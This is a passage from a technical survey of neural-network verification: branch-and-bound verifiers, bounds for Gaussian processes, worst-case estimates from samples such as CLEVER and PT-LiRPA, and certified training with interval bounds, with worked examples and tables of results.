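Across 690 problems, Oliva's median speed-up over the same verifier without the new ordering was about 2.2 times. The mean was higher, at about 7.3 times, because a few problems ran up to 81 times faster. One problem took about 50 times as long with the new ordering.

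Ren and colleagues instead reduce the number of bounds a verifier computes. Their tool, BMiner, splits several neurons at once and skips the intermediate pieces, since most of those would only show that more splitting is needed. One version doubles the number of splits it skips until a piece passes, then searches backwards for the point where pieces start to pass. The other extrapolates, so if the original bound misses by 2 and the bound after four splits misses by 1, it tries eight splits next.

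On one problem, the doubling version computed an average of 11.2 bounds for sequences of 16 to 40 splits, and the extrapolating version computed 6.3. The extrapolating version took 17% to 29% less time on average than α,β-CROWN, depending on the network. On individual problems, the difference ranged from 44.7% less time to 16.7% more.

Both papers used the same five network designs and a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, but their results for the tools they have in common are very different.

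| Tool | Solved in Zhang and colleagues (of 690) | Solved in Ren and colleagues (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Branch and bound in simple order | 276 | not tested |
| α,β-CROWN | 307 | 371 |
| NeuralSAT | 343 | not tested |
| Oliva (greedy version in the first test) | 539 | 328 |
| BMiner, extrapolating version | not tested | 385 |

Oliva solved far more problems than α,β-CROWN in the first comparison and fewer in the second, even though the two papers share three authors. In the second, Oliva found 44 violations to α,β-CROWN's 7 but proved only 284 requirements to its 364. The choice of problems probably explains part of the reversal, because Zhang and colleagues chose input sets large enough to force their baseline to split. Neither table shows which tool has the tighter bound on a problem that both leave unsolved.

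### Convergence for Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process has no neurons to switch on or off, so splitting can't generally reach an exact answer in a finite number of steps. It can still get as close as anyone wants, as Patanè, Blaas and colleagues prove for the model's prediction in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (2021). The prediction is the posterior mean in regression and a set of class probabilities, averaged over all the functions in the posterior, in classification. These are ordinary functions of the input, so each has a definite highest and lowest value over the input set.

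The method first bounds the posterior mean, which is a weighted sum of kernel values, one for each training point. For common kernels, each value depends on a distance between the input and the training point. The method bounds the kernel above and below with straight lines as functions of that distance, chooses the upper or lower line for each training point according to the sign of its weight, and adds up the weighted lines.

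Suppose the only training point is at 0 and has weight 1, so the mean is exp(−x²), and let x lie between 0 and 1. The true minimum is exp(−1), about 0.368. The line below the kernel gives a safe lower bound of 0.303, which is too low by 0.065. Splitting at x = 0.5 reduces the error to 0.033, and splitting the right half at 0.75 reduces it to 0.010.

The posterior variance is harder to bound. Standard software can find an upper bound by solving a convex optimisation problem. Finding the lowest variance exactly means solving an NP-hard problem, so Patanè and colleagues replace the curved function with straight lines and compute a safe lower bound.

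For two classes and a common choice of likelihood, the class probability is

Φ(μ/√(c + v)),

where μ is the posterior mean, v is the posterior variance, c is a positive constant and Φ is the normal distribution function from earlier. The probability always rises with μ. A larger variance pulls it towards one half. If c = 1, μ lies between 1 and 2, and v lies between 0.5 and 1, the lowest possible probability is Φ(1/√2), or about 0.76, and the highest is Φ(2/√1.5), or about 0.95.

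As in interval arithmetic, these limits may combine a mean and a variance that never occur at the same input. Branch and bound removes this error by shrinking the box of inputs. It halves a box along a randomly chosen input dimension and looks for witnesses at the points that gave the extreme values of the relaxed mean and variance.

For any ε above zero, the algorithm provably reaches a gap of at most ε after finitely many splits. As a box shrinks, the bounds on the mean and variance approach their true extremes within it, and those extremes approach each other because the mean and variance are continuous. The bounds on the class probability therefore approach the witness too. This means there is a box size below which the gap is at most ε in every box, and cutting the input set into boxes that small takes finitely many splits.

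The theorem doesn't give the required number of splits in advance. In the worst case, that number grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of ten inputs three times gives 2³⁰ boxes, or about a billion. The images in the experiments had 14 × 14 pixels, and halving the range of every pixel once would give about 10⁵⁹ boxes. Patanè and colleagues therefore let only a few important pixels change, such as ten in each of the two images they examined most closely. With m > 2 classes, the proof also needs a grid of about 1/εᵐ cells, which is a million for three classes and ε = 0.01.

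Within those limits, the method is a strong test of attacks. Patanè and colleagues compared it with a gradient attack designed for Gaussian processes, using one test point from each of four datasets and input sets of increasing size. Branch and bound found inputs that changed the classification in all four cases. The attack found none for the two-dimensional data or the handwritten digit. On a picture of clothing, it succeeded but underestimated the worst change. At the two-dimensional point, the gradient led away from the boundary between the classes, so enlarging the input set didn't help. The attack worked well only on the spam data, where the model was almost linear near the test point.

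A small guaranteed error also makes it easier to compare models. Patanè and colleagues measured how far the class probability could vary around 50 test points per dataset, using two standard ways of approximating the posterior, the Laplace approximation and expectation propagation. With ε = 0.01, each measured range is at most 0.02 too wide, so any larger difference must come from the models. They report that expectation propagation gave models about five times as robust as the Laplace approximation did on the two-dimensional data and the digits.

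The method determines how extreme the prediction can be to within ε, but not how much a function drawn from the posterior can vary. The random linear functions used earlier have a mean of zero everywhere, so as a regression model they are perfectly robust by Patanè and colleagues' definition. Yet with weights of standard deviation 3, about 42% of the functions fall by more than 0.5 somewhere in the small square around the test point. Proving convergence for the mean therefore doesn't show how loose the bound is on the probability of such a fall.

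## Estimating the worst case from samples

A simple way to look for a model's worst case is to run the model on many random inputs and keep the largest output. That output is a witness value, and so a lower bound on the worst-case value, but estimating how far the output falls below that value is much harder.

### What a sample shows by itself

Suppose we draw n inputs independently and uniformly from the input set, and the largest output is M. If more than 1% of the input set gives outputs above M, then every sample missed the 1% of inputs with the highest outputs. The probability that all n samples miss that 1% is 0.99ⁿ, which is just under 5% for n = 299. So after 299 samples, we can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the input set gives an output above M.

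The statistician Samuel Wilks published results of this kind in 1942. The required number of samples doesn't depend on the model or on how many inputs it has. But these results don't limit how high the remaining 1% of outputs can go.

A model that adds up the changes to 784 pixels, each between −r and r, has a worst-case value of 784r. Random changes mostly cancel, so the largest of a million random outputs is typically about 79r. We can correctly say with 95% confidence that at most 0.0003% of the input set gives a higher output, but 79r is still only about a tenth of the worst-case value. Interval arithmetic gives the exact answer, 784r, almost immediately.

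### What a Lipschitz constant adds

A Lipschitz constant L limits how far the largest sample can fall short. Let x\* be an input that produces the worst-case value. Any sample within a distance Δ/L of x\* has an output at most Δ below the worst-case value. The samples therefore miss by more than Δ only if none of them falls within Δ/L of x\*. If the ball of that radius fills a share v of the input set, the probability that all n samples miss it is

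(1 − v)ⁿ.

In d dimensions, a ball of radius r has volume π^(d/2) × r^d/Γ(d/2 + 1), where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. A ball of radius Δ/L = 0.1 fills 3.1% of a cube with sides of length 1 in two dimensions, but about 0.000000026% in ten. The middle column below gives the number of samples needed for 95% confidence.

| Inputs | Whole ball inside the cube | Worst input at a corner |
|---|---|---|
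| 2 | 94 | 380 |
| 5 | about 57,000 | about 1.8 million |
| 10 | about 12 billion | about 12 trillion |

The last column allows for x\* being at a corner of the cube, where only a quarter of the ball lies inside the cube in two dimensions and only 1/1,024 in ten. Maxima are often at corners, and a linear function over a cube always has a maximum at one of them. Since nobody knows in advance where x\* is, a guarantee has to be based on the last column.

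A loose Lipschitz constant is also expensive. With ten inputs, doubling L multiplies the number of samples by about 1,024.

Estimating the Lipschitz constant L from data weakens the guarantee. In *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019) point out that the slope between two data points never exceeds the true constant, and that some common ways of correcting the estimate upwards are provably unreliable. They fit a smooth curve to the distribution of measured slopes and estimate where the distribution ends. This works only if the data cover a region where the function is steepest. For 1.5 × sin(q), for example, this condition holds if the data include values on both sides of q = 0.

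### Extrapolating from the two largest samples

*Extreme value theory* studies the largest values in random samples. If the top few sampled outputs are close together, the model's true maximum is probably not far above them, but if they are spread out, it could be much higher.

Laurens de Haan turned this idea into a confidence interval in 1981, and de Carvalho (2011), in *Confidence intervals for the minimum of a function using extreme value statistics*, explains and tests it. For a maximum, let Y₁ be the largest sampled output and Y₂ the second largest. The interval runs from Y₁ to

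Y₁ + (Y₁ − Y₂)/((1 − p)^(−1/α) − 1).

The probability that the interval contains the worst-case value approaches 1 − p as the number of samples grows. The number α describes how rare near-worst inputs are. The share of the input set whose outputs are within t of the maximum shrinks in proportion to t^α.

In the running example, that share is exactly t for small t, so α = 1. With 100 samples, the two largest outputs are typically about 0.49 and 0.48. For 95% confidence, the formula multiplies the difference of 0.01 by 19, which gives an interval from 0.49 to 0.68.

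De Carvalho tested the method on functions with two inputs and known minimum values. For one function with many local dips and a minimum of 0, the average 95% interval from 10,000 samples ran from −6.19 to 0.56. With 500,000 samples it ran from −0.03 to 0.001. The results give the average endpoints but not how often the intervals contained the true minimum. The theory doesn't give that frequency for a finite sample either, because it describes only what happens as the sample grows without limit.

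### PT-LiRPA

In verifiers such as CROWN, the pre-activation bounds become looser from layer to layer. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, replace them with ranges estimated from samples. Their method, PT-LiRPA, works as follows:

1. Run random inputs through the network, and record the lowest and highest value that enters each neuron.
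2. Widen each range by a margin based on de Haan's formula.
3. Use the result in place of the guaranteed range, and compute the linear bounds as usual.

Wilks's result alone gives a guarantee for only a chosen share of the input set, such as 99.9%. The second step adds a margin that is meant to extend the guarantee to every input. If each end of each range is wrong with probability at most p, all the ranges for m neurons are correct with probability at least 1 − 2mp.

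Marzari and colleagues illustrate the method on a network with two inputs and four hidden neurons.

| Method | Range for the output |
|---|---|
| Exact solver | −33.0 to 18.9 |
| Interval arithmetic | −56 to 32 |
| CROWN | −42 to 24.3 |
| CROWN with sampled ranges and margins | −34.9 to 24.3 |
| Samples of the output alone, with margins | −34.0 to 18.8 |

The last range falls slightly short of the true maximum, even with its margin. PT-LiRPA's range contains the true maximum because the relaxation is still loose enough to make up for the sampling error.

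Sampled ranges tighten the bounds substantially on larger networks. Marzari and colleagues also computed the exact range of each of the ten outputs for one image and a digit network with 1,024 neurons per layer. The upper bounds from α-CROWN were 0.45 too high on average, and using sampled ranges cut this to 0.19. All ten resulting ranges still contained the exact ones. Across seven networks, with ten images each, sampled ranges gave an average certified radius 1.6 to 3.6 times that of CROWN. On two sets of competition problems, α,β-CROWN left 8 of 96 unresolved within the time limit. The version with sampled ranges declared all 8 safe, but no exact method has confirmed those answers.

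### Why the tightened bound is no longer safe

A sampled range can be too narrow, in which case the verifier's lines don't bound the neuron's output on every input. Suppose the running example feeds into one more neuron, so that the output is 1,000 × ReLU(f(x) − 0.495). The worst-case value is 5. With 300 random samples, there is a 22% chance that none gives f(x) above 0.495. If that happens and no margin is added to the sampled range, the verifier treats the new neuron as always off and returns a bound of 0.

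A margin makes this less likely but can't rule it out. Wu and colleagues' tool also samples each neuron's range, but it checks its lines against a guaranteed range, so its final bound remains safe.

Marzari and colleagues derive two limits on the sampling error, one from a Lipschitz constant and one from extreme value theory, and call both "qualitative". The Lipschitz limit uses the volume of the whole ball, even when part of the ball lies outside the input set. It also doesn't divide by the volume of the input set. That volume is 16 in their small example, so the limit overstates by a factor of at least 16 the chance that a sample lands in the ball.

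The extreme value version has a more serious problem. The preprint prints the exponent in de Haan's formula as −α instead of −1/α. For α = 5 and p = 0.05, the printed formula multiplies the difference between the two largest samples by 3.4 instead of 97. With many samples, the resulting interval contains the true maximum about 28% of the time instead of 95%.

The stated 99% confidence is also hard to reconcile with the size of the margins. With p = 0.01 and 350,000 samples, the average margin was about 8% of the lowest sampled value. But for a network with 1,000 neurons, that p makes 1 − 2mp equal to −19, so there is no guarantee. Reaching 99% would require a p 2,000 times smaller and margins roughly 2,000 times as wide. Splitting the input set adds more chances of error, because the verifier samples new ranges for each piece and all of them must be correct. The measured bounds may still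 be good estimates, but the theory doesn't establish 99% confidence in them.

### The CLEVER score

CLEVER applies extreme value theory to slopes instead of outputs. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, designed it to estimate a safe radius for networks too large to verify. If the correct class leads by g at some input, and the lead changes by at most L per unit of distance nearby, the classification cannot change within a distance g/L. CLEVER estimates L in four steps:

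1. Draw 1,024 random inputs from a ball around the original input, compute the slope of the lead at each, and keep the steepest.
2. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
3. Fit a *reverse Weibull* distribution to these maxima. This distribution has a highest possible value, which serves as the estimate of L.
4. Divide g by L, and cap the result at the radius of the ball.

The third step relies on a theorem about the maxima of large samples. If these maxima, suitably rescaled, approach a fixed distribution as the samples grow, that distribution must belong to one of three families. Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull family because slopes in a network with a finite Lipschitz constant have an upper limit. In a statistical test, this distribution fitted the maxima well for nearly every image.

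That test can check only the sampled slopes, but L depends on the steepest slope anywhere in the ball. If a much steeper region fills one ten-millionth of the ball, there is about a 95% chance that all 512,000 samples miss it, in which case it has no effect on the fit.

Attacks show that the score is sometimes too high to be a valid lower limit on the safe radius. For Inception-v3, a large photograph classifier, the score exceeded the Euclidean distance of a known attack on 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. On two other large networks, this happened on at most 4% of images. For a small photograph classifier, with the most likely wrong class as the target, the average score was 0.599, but the attack succeeded at an average distance of 0.262.

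### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes a way to make the score fail completely. A network can first round each input up to the next multiple of 1/255, which hardly affects its answers. The output then changes only in jumps, so its slope is zero at almost every input. CLEVER therefore measures a slope of zero and gives the network the highest possible score.

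After the rounding, the true safe radius in the running example (output limit 0.4, starting input x = 0.8) is still about 0.2, but the score equals the radius of the sampling ball, however large that ball is.

CLEVER is meant only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which rules out functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaces the jumps with very steep ramps. If the ramps take up a billionth of the range of a single input, there is about a 0.05% chance that any of 512,000 samples lands on one. Rounding inside a computer can also turn small slopes into zeros, and the method gives no warning when this happens. Goodfellow concludes that CLEVER's estimate of a bound should not be treated as a bound.

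Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reply in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the score is for designers who can see inside the network. A designer who knows about the rounding step can compute slopes as if that step passed its input through unchanged. They tested this on a 121-layer photograph classifier. Coarser rounding of the pixels lowered the average score for the most likely wrong class from 0.142 to 0.102, so the masked slopes no longer inflated it. They also proposed a version that accounts for the network's curvature. On a smaller network, this version's average score was 0.026, compared with 0.024 for the original, while an attack succeeded at an average distance of 0.101.

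This reply deals with obstacles the designer knows about. Goodfellow had already accepted that designers who know about them might get reasonable estimates, and was more concerned about failures that nobody notices. The reply also doesn't make the estimate a guarantee. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) lists CLEVER among methods with statistical guarantees but notes the same soundness problem. The CLEVER score remains a standard reference, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still presents it as the extreme value method for estimating Lipschitz constants.

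### Forecasting rare outputs of language models

A newer use of extreme value theory has a more modest goal, and researchers can check its results. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely a language model is to give a harmful answer to the worst of a large number of future queries. It measures the probability q of a harmful answer for each test query, then fits a trend to the ten queries with the highest q and extends it to larger numbers of queries.

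Under the assumed trend, −ln q shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in a thousand. That halves −ln q, and halving it again for each further tenfold increase gives forecasts of about 3% for the worst query in 10,000 and 18% for the worst in 100,000.

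Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries about dangerous substances to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries underestimated the actual value 72% of the time.

These forecasts estimate a model's worst behaviour on a given number of queries drawn from the same source as the test queries. They don't bound how badly the model could behave under attack, because an attacker can choose queries that this source would almost never produce.

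### Three statements that are easy to confuse

Suppose someone runs the running example on 598 random inputs, and the highest output is 0.495. Sampling and proof then support three different statements.

| Statement | In the running example | Extra information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on how often bad outputs occur | With 95% confidence, at most 0.5% of inputs give more than 0.495 | None |
| Confidence statement about the maximum | With 95% confidence, no input gives more than 0.505 | A correct Lipschitz constant, here 1 |
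| Guarantee for every input | No input gives more than 0.5 | A proof, such as the joint constraint on both ReLUs |

The limit on how often bad outputs occur is useful if inputs arise by chance in the same way as the samples. It offers little protection against an attacker, who can look for inputs in the remaining 0.5%. Such a limit can also be guaranteed. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide the input space into regions and use those they find to be safe or unsafe to compute a range that is certain to contain the probability of a safe output. The range doesn't measure how bad the unsafe outputs are.

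The confidence statement about the maximum covers every input, but it can be false. The 95% refers to the sampling procedure, not to the share of inputs that are safe. If many people each drew their own 598 inputs, at most 5% of them would get a limit below the true maximum. Someone who draws an unlucky sample can't tell from the sample alone.

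## Why the same method is tight on some networks and loose on others

The same verifier can get very different results on two networks with the same layers and the same task. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained pairs of seven-layer image classifiers, one on images altered by PGD and the other with a method that also penalises a proven bound. The same branch-and-bound verifier then checked both networks, with up to 600 seconds per image. The table gives percentages of CIFAR-10 test images, with the certified share measured on the first 500.

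| Largest pixel change | Training | Correct without changes | Correct under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | attacked images | 88.23 | 73.26 | 1.2 |
| 2/255 | bound penalty | 81.55 | 70.71 | 64.4 |
| 8/255 | attacked images | 78.16 | 41.62 | 0.0 |
| 8/255 | bound penalty | 55.13 | 36.80 | 35.8 |

At 2/255, the gap between the attack result and the proven bound is about 72 points for the first network and 6 for the second. The attack may have missed bad inputs, so the larger gap doesn't prove the bounds are loose. But on one digit network trained on attacked images, CROWN certified only 1% of the test images and later verifiers certified more than 70%, so most of that network's gap came from CROWN's loose bound. In Salman and colleagues' experiments, networks trained with a relaxation also had much smaller gaps than the other networks.

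### Training against the bound itself

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, use interval arithmetic for certified training. For each training image, they take the lowest score that the intervals allow for the correct class and the highest score they allow for every other class. The training loss is

κ × (loss on the real scores) + (1 − κ) × (loss on these worst-case scores).

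At the start of training, interval bounds are too loose for the second part of the loss to be useful. Training therefore begins with κ = 1 and an input set of size zero, then gradually lowers κ to 0.5 and enlarges the input set.

The second part of the loss penalises weights that widen the interval bound, even if they have no effect on the true worst case. Suppose two hidden neurons both pass on an input x between −1 and 1, and the output is 3 times the first minus 2 times the second. The output is x, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −5 to 5. With output weights of 1 and 0, the network computes the same function and interval arithmetic gives the exact range, −1 to 1. Both versions have the same ordinary loss, but the second has a lower loss on the worst-case scores.

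On digit networks trained this way, Gowal and colleagues compared interval arithmetic with an exact solver. For pixel changes up to 0.1, interval arithmetic gave an upper limit of 2.92% on robust error and the solver gave 2.23%. For changes up to 0.2, the figures were 4.53% and 4.48%. The true error could be slightly lower than the solver's figures, because they may count images the solver couldn't settle in time as vulnerable.

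This training can reverse the usual ranking of methods. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) applied three methods to digit classifiers trained with interval bounds. These are the resulting upper limits on robust error, in percent.

| Largest pixel change | Interval arithmetic | CROWN | Fast-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.83 | 7.05 | 8.90 |
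| 0.2 | 7.37 | 24.17 | 45.37 |
| 0.3 | 10.68 | 65.26 | 97.77 |
| 0.4 | 16.76 | 99.57 | 99.98 |

The interval result at 0.3 proves that CROWN's figure is at least 54 points too high. This is probably because CROWN and Fast-Lin keep only one line below each ReLU, and a sloping line drops below zero where the real output is zero. Interval arithmetic never allows a ReLU's output to be negative. Likewise, in the running example, a lower line with a slope of 1 gave a bound of 3, while intervals gave 1. The full triangle relaxation keeps both lower edges, so it can't be looser than intervals if it starts from the same pre-activation bounds.

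### When interval bounds are exact

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, worked out which weights make interval bounds exact. They start with deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no ReLUs. If every input can change by up to ε, the outputs of a two-layer network with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ can change by up to

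|W₂W₁| ε exactly, and |W₂| |W₁| ε according to interval arithmetic,

where the bars make every entry of a matrix positive and ε stands for a list with one entry per input. The exact formula adds up the paths from an input to an output before removing the signs, so paths with opposite signs cancel. Interval arithmetic removes the signs first. The two agree for every input box only if, for each pair of input and output, no two paths have opposite signs. The paths with weights 3 and −2 break this condition.

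The condition severely limits what a network can compute. Four paths connect two inputs to two outputs through a hidden neuron with no zero weights. The product of the four paths' weights is positive, because each of the neuron's four weights appears in it twice. If interval bounds are exact, each input's overall effect on each output has the same sign as the path between them, so three of the signs determine the fourth. A network with no zero weights therefore can't compute both x + y and x − y with exact interval bounds. With d inputs and d outputs, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs are free, which is 19 out of 100 when d = 10.

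Most networks don't meet the condition, so Mao and colleagues measure how close they come. *Propagation tightness*, written τ, is

τ = width of the exact output range ÷ width of the interval range.

When τ = 1, the interval bound is exact. The network with weights 3 and −2 has τ = 1/5. For a linear network, multiplying the matrices gives the widths of both the true range and the interval bound, without a search for the worst case. The two ranges have the same centre, so the upper bound is too high by 1 − τ times half the interval width. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles this excess but leaves τ unchanged.

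For a ReLU network, the exact range is generally too hard to compute. Mao and colleagues therefore record which neurons are on at a given input, ignore the others, and compute the tightness ratio as if the network were linear. This *local* tightness is exact for any box around the input small enough that no neuron switches on or off within it, but is only a proxy for larger boxes.

| Running example | Local τ | True τ |
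|---|---|---|
| x within 0.1 of 0.8 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| x within 0.1 of 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| x within 0.4 of 0.3 | 1 | 0.45 |

In the last row, both neurons are unstable. Interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.4 to 0.7, while the true range is 0 to 0.5.

Mao and colleagues checked the proxy against an exact solver on small three-layer networks. For digits, its average error was at most 0.5% up to the training radius of 0.05 and 2.2% at twice that radius. On CIFAR-10, it overestimated the tightness of an interval-trained network by about 1.2%. These errors are small, but the study did not make the same comparison for its larger networks.

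### The effects of width, depth and training

Before training, the weights are random, so the paths between an input and an output have random signs and mostly cancel. With 500 hidden neurons, the exact effect is roughly proportional to √500, while the interval estimate is proportional to 500. A two-layer linear network of this size has an average τ of about 0.056. Six such layers give a τ of at most 0.056³, so the interval range is more than 5,000 times too wide. Starting with smaller weights doesn't help, because it shrinks the exact and interval ranges by the same factor.

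The training method greatly affects τ. Mao and colleagues compared five methods on the same four-layer architecture for CIFAR-10. COLT trains on attacks against relaxed regions inside the network and uses no interval bounds. IBP-R adds a weak interval penalty, and SABR computes interval bounds only for a small box around an attacked input. Accuracy and certified accuracy are percentages, and the accuracy figures for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.

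| Training | τ at 2/255 | Accuracy | Certified | τ at 8/255 | Accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2 | not given | 0.007 | 69.3 | not given |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4 | 60.7 | 0.057 | 51.7 | 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2 | 62.0 | 0.124 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| Interval bounds | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

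At 2/255, interval ranges are about 1,000 times too wide on the PGD-trained network and 1.25 times too wide on the interval-trained one. Yet the interval-trained network has the lowest certified accuracy in its column, because the certified figures come from stronger verifiers, which can prove many images robust even where interval bounds are loose. At 8/255, by contrast, the two networks with the highest τ also have the most certified images.

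A larger training radius can raise τ too. On a three-layer network, interval training raised τ to 0.98 as the radius grew, while PGD training barely changed it. With SABR, τ depends mainly on the size of the small box, even when the radius of the requirement changes.

After interval training, extra width and extra depth have different effects. In a digit network with six hidden layers, widening each layer from 100 to 400 neurons lowered τ from 0.871 to 0.803 but raised certified accuracy from 67.71% to 79.89%. On CIFAR-10, adding layers improved certified accuracy on the training images up to seven layers, but beyond that τ rose and accuracy fell. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the stronger restrictions needed in training to keep a deep network's intervals narrow.

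### The cost in accuracy

In the table of training methods, accuracy falls at every step from PGD to interval training, by a total of 18 percentage points at 2/255 and 27 at 8/255. Some of this loss is avoidable, because extra tightness can lower accuracy without making more images provable. When Mao and colleagues shrank SABR's box, both ordinary and certified accuracy improved until the tightness τ dropped below about 0.5.

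Recent methods therefore combine attacks with interval bounds. De Palma also trains the network to match the internal values of a PGD-trained one. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this raised average accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. The PGD-trained network reached 88.23% average accuracy, almost 7 points higher. At 8/255, the gap was 23 points.

Differences of a point or two between training methods are weak evidence that one is better. The benchmark *CTBENCH* (2024) tuned all methods in the same way and found that the claimed advantage of recent methods over older ones shrank considerably. It also found that loosening the restrictions on the network is crucial, especially for large radii. Even certified training leaves some images unresolved, as the timeouts in the 2026 competition benchmark showed.

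### Networks designed for interval bounds

Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, design a network whose structure makes it easy to bound. It computes P(x) − Q(x), where P and Q are subnetworks whose outputs never fall when an input rises. The highest value of P is therefore at the top corner of the input box, and the lowest value of Q is at the bottom corner. Subtracting the second from the first gives a safe upper bound, and swapping the corners gives a lower one. Interval arithmetic gives the same range on these networks but took about ten times as long in their tests.

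The running example has this form, with P = a and Q = 2b, and its computed range is −1 to 1. The same function can be written as (a − b) − b. Since a − b never decreases and never exceeds 0.5, using P = a − b and Q = b gives a range of −0.5 to 0.5. The upper bound is now exact, although the function and the bounding method are the same.

Fingerhut and colleagues prove that no choice of P and Q can make the range narrower than the function's *total variation*. For a function of one input, total variation is the sum of all its rises and falls across the input set. The running example rises by 0.5 and falls by 0.5, so its total variation is 1. The second version reaches this minimum, but its range is still twice as wide as the true one because the function both rises and falls.

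The training loss is the prediction error plus β times the width of the computed range. They tested it on a curve with one input and a simulation of two connected water tanks. Accuracy is measured by R², where 1 means a perfect fit. The width ratio is the width of the computed range divided by that of the range of sampled outputs, so larger values are worse, unlike τ, where larger values are better.

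| β | Curve: accuracy | Curve: width ratio | Tanks: accuracy | Tanks: width ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.985 | 1.821 | 1.000 | 1.883 |
| 0.01 | 0.986 | 1.024 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.05 | 0.988 | 1.004 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 0.2 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.939 | 1.000 | 0.865 | 1.000 |

A small penalty removes nearly all the excess width with almost no loss of accuracy. From β = 0.05 upwards, the computed range is almost the same as the sampled one. With no excess left to remove, a stronger penalty can narrow the range only by making the function itself vary less, which is why accuracy falls in the last two rows. For example, cutting the top off the running example's tent at 0.4 would lower both the bound and the worst-case value, but the network would then give wrong answers near the peak.

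The computed range is guaranteed to contain every possible output, so the true range lies between the sampled range and the computed one. Close agreement between those two is therefore strong evidence that the bounds are tight here. But the published ratios compare average widths over many input boxes, so the bounds could be looser on a few narrow boxes. The ratios also cover only the network's output, which can differ from how the tanks actually behave.

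### Why a tightness figure does not carry over

A tightness figure applies only to the combination of method, network and input set it was measured on. Retraining alone can change it a thousandfold, as the five CIFAR-10 networks show, so a figure measured before retraining can't be used to predict how loose the bounds will be afterwards.

Changing the number of layers can also reverse a ranking. Fingerhut and colleagues compared several methods on networks they trained on the curve without a width penalty, and found these width ratios.

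| Layers | Interval arithmetic | Zonotopes | CROWN | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.58 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 1.44 | 1.26 | 1.00 |

Interval bounds are by far the loosest for two-layer networks, but they are tighter than zonotope and CROWN bounds for eight-layer ones. In Mao and colleagues' untrained networks, by contrast, interval bounds became exponentially looser with depth.

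The input set and the chosen output also matter. For a network with 100 inputs, the width ratio was 1.17 when all the inputs could vary and 1.03 when only two could. For an eight-layer model of the water tanks, the ratio was 1.08 when the network predicted the next water levels and 1.37 when it predicted the change in those levels. The next levels never fall when the current levels rise, which suits this kind of network, but the change in levels can either rise or fall.
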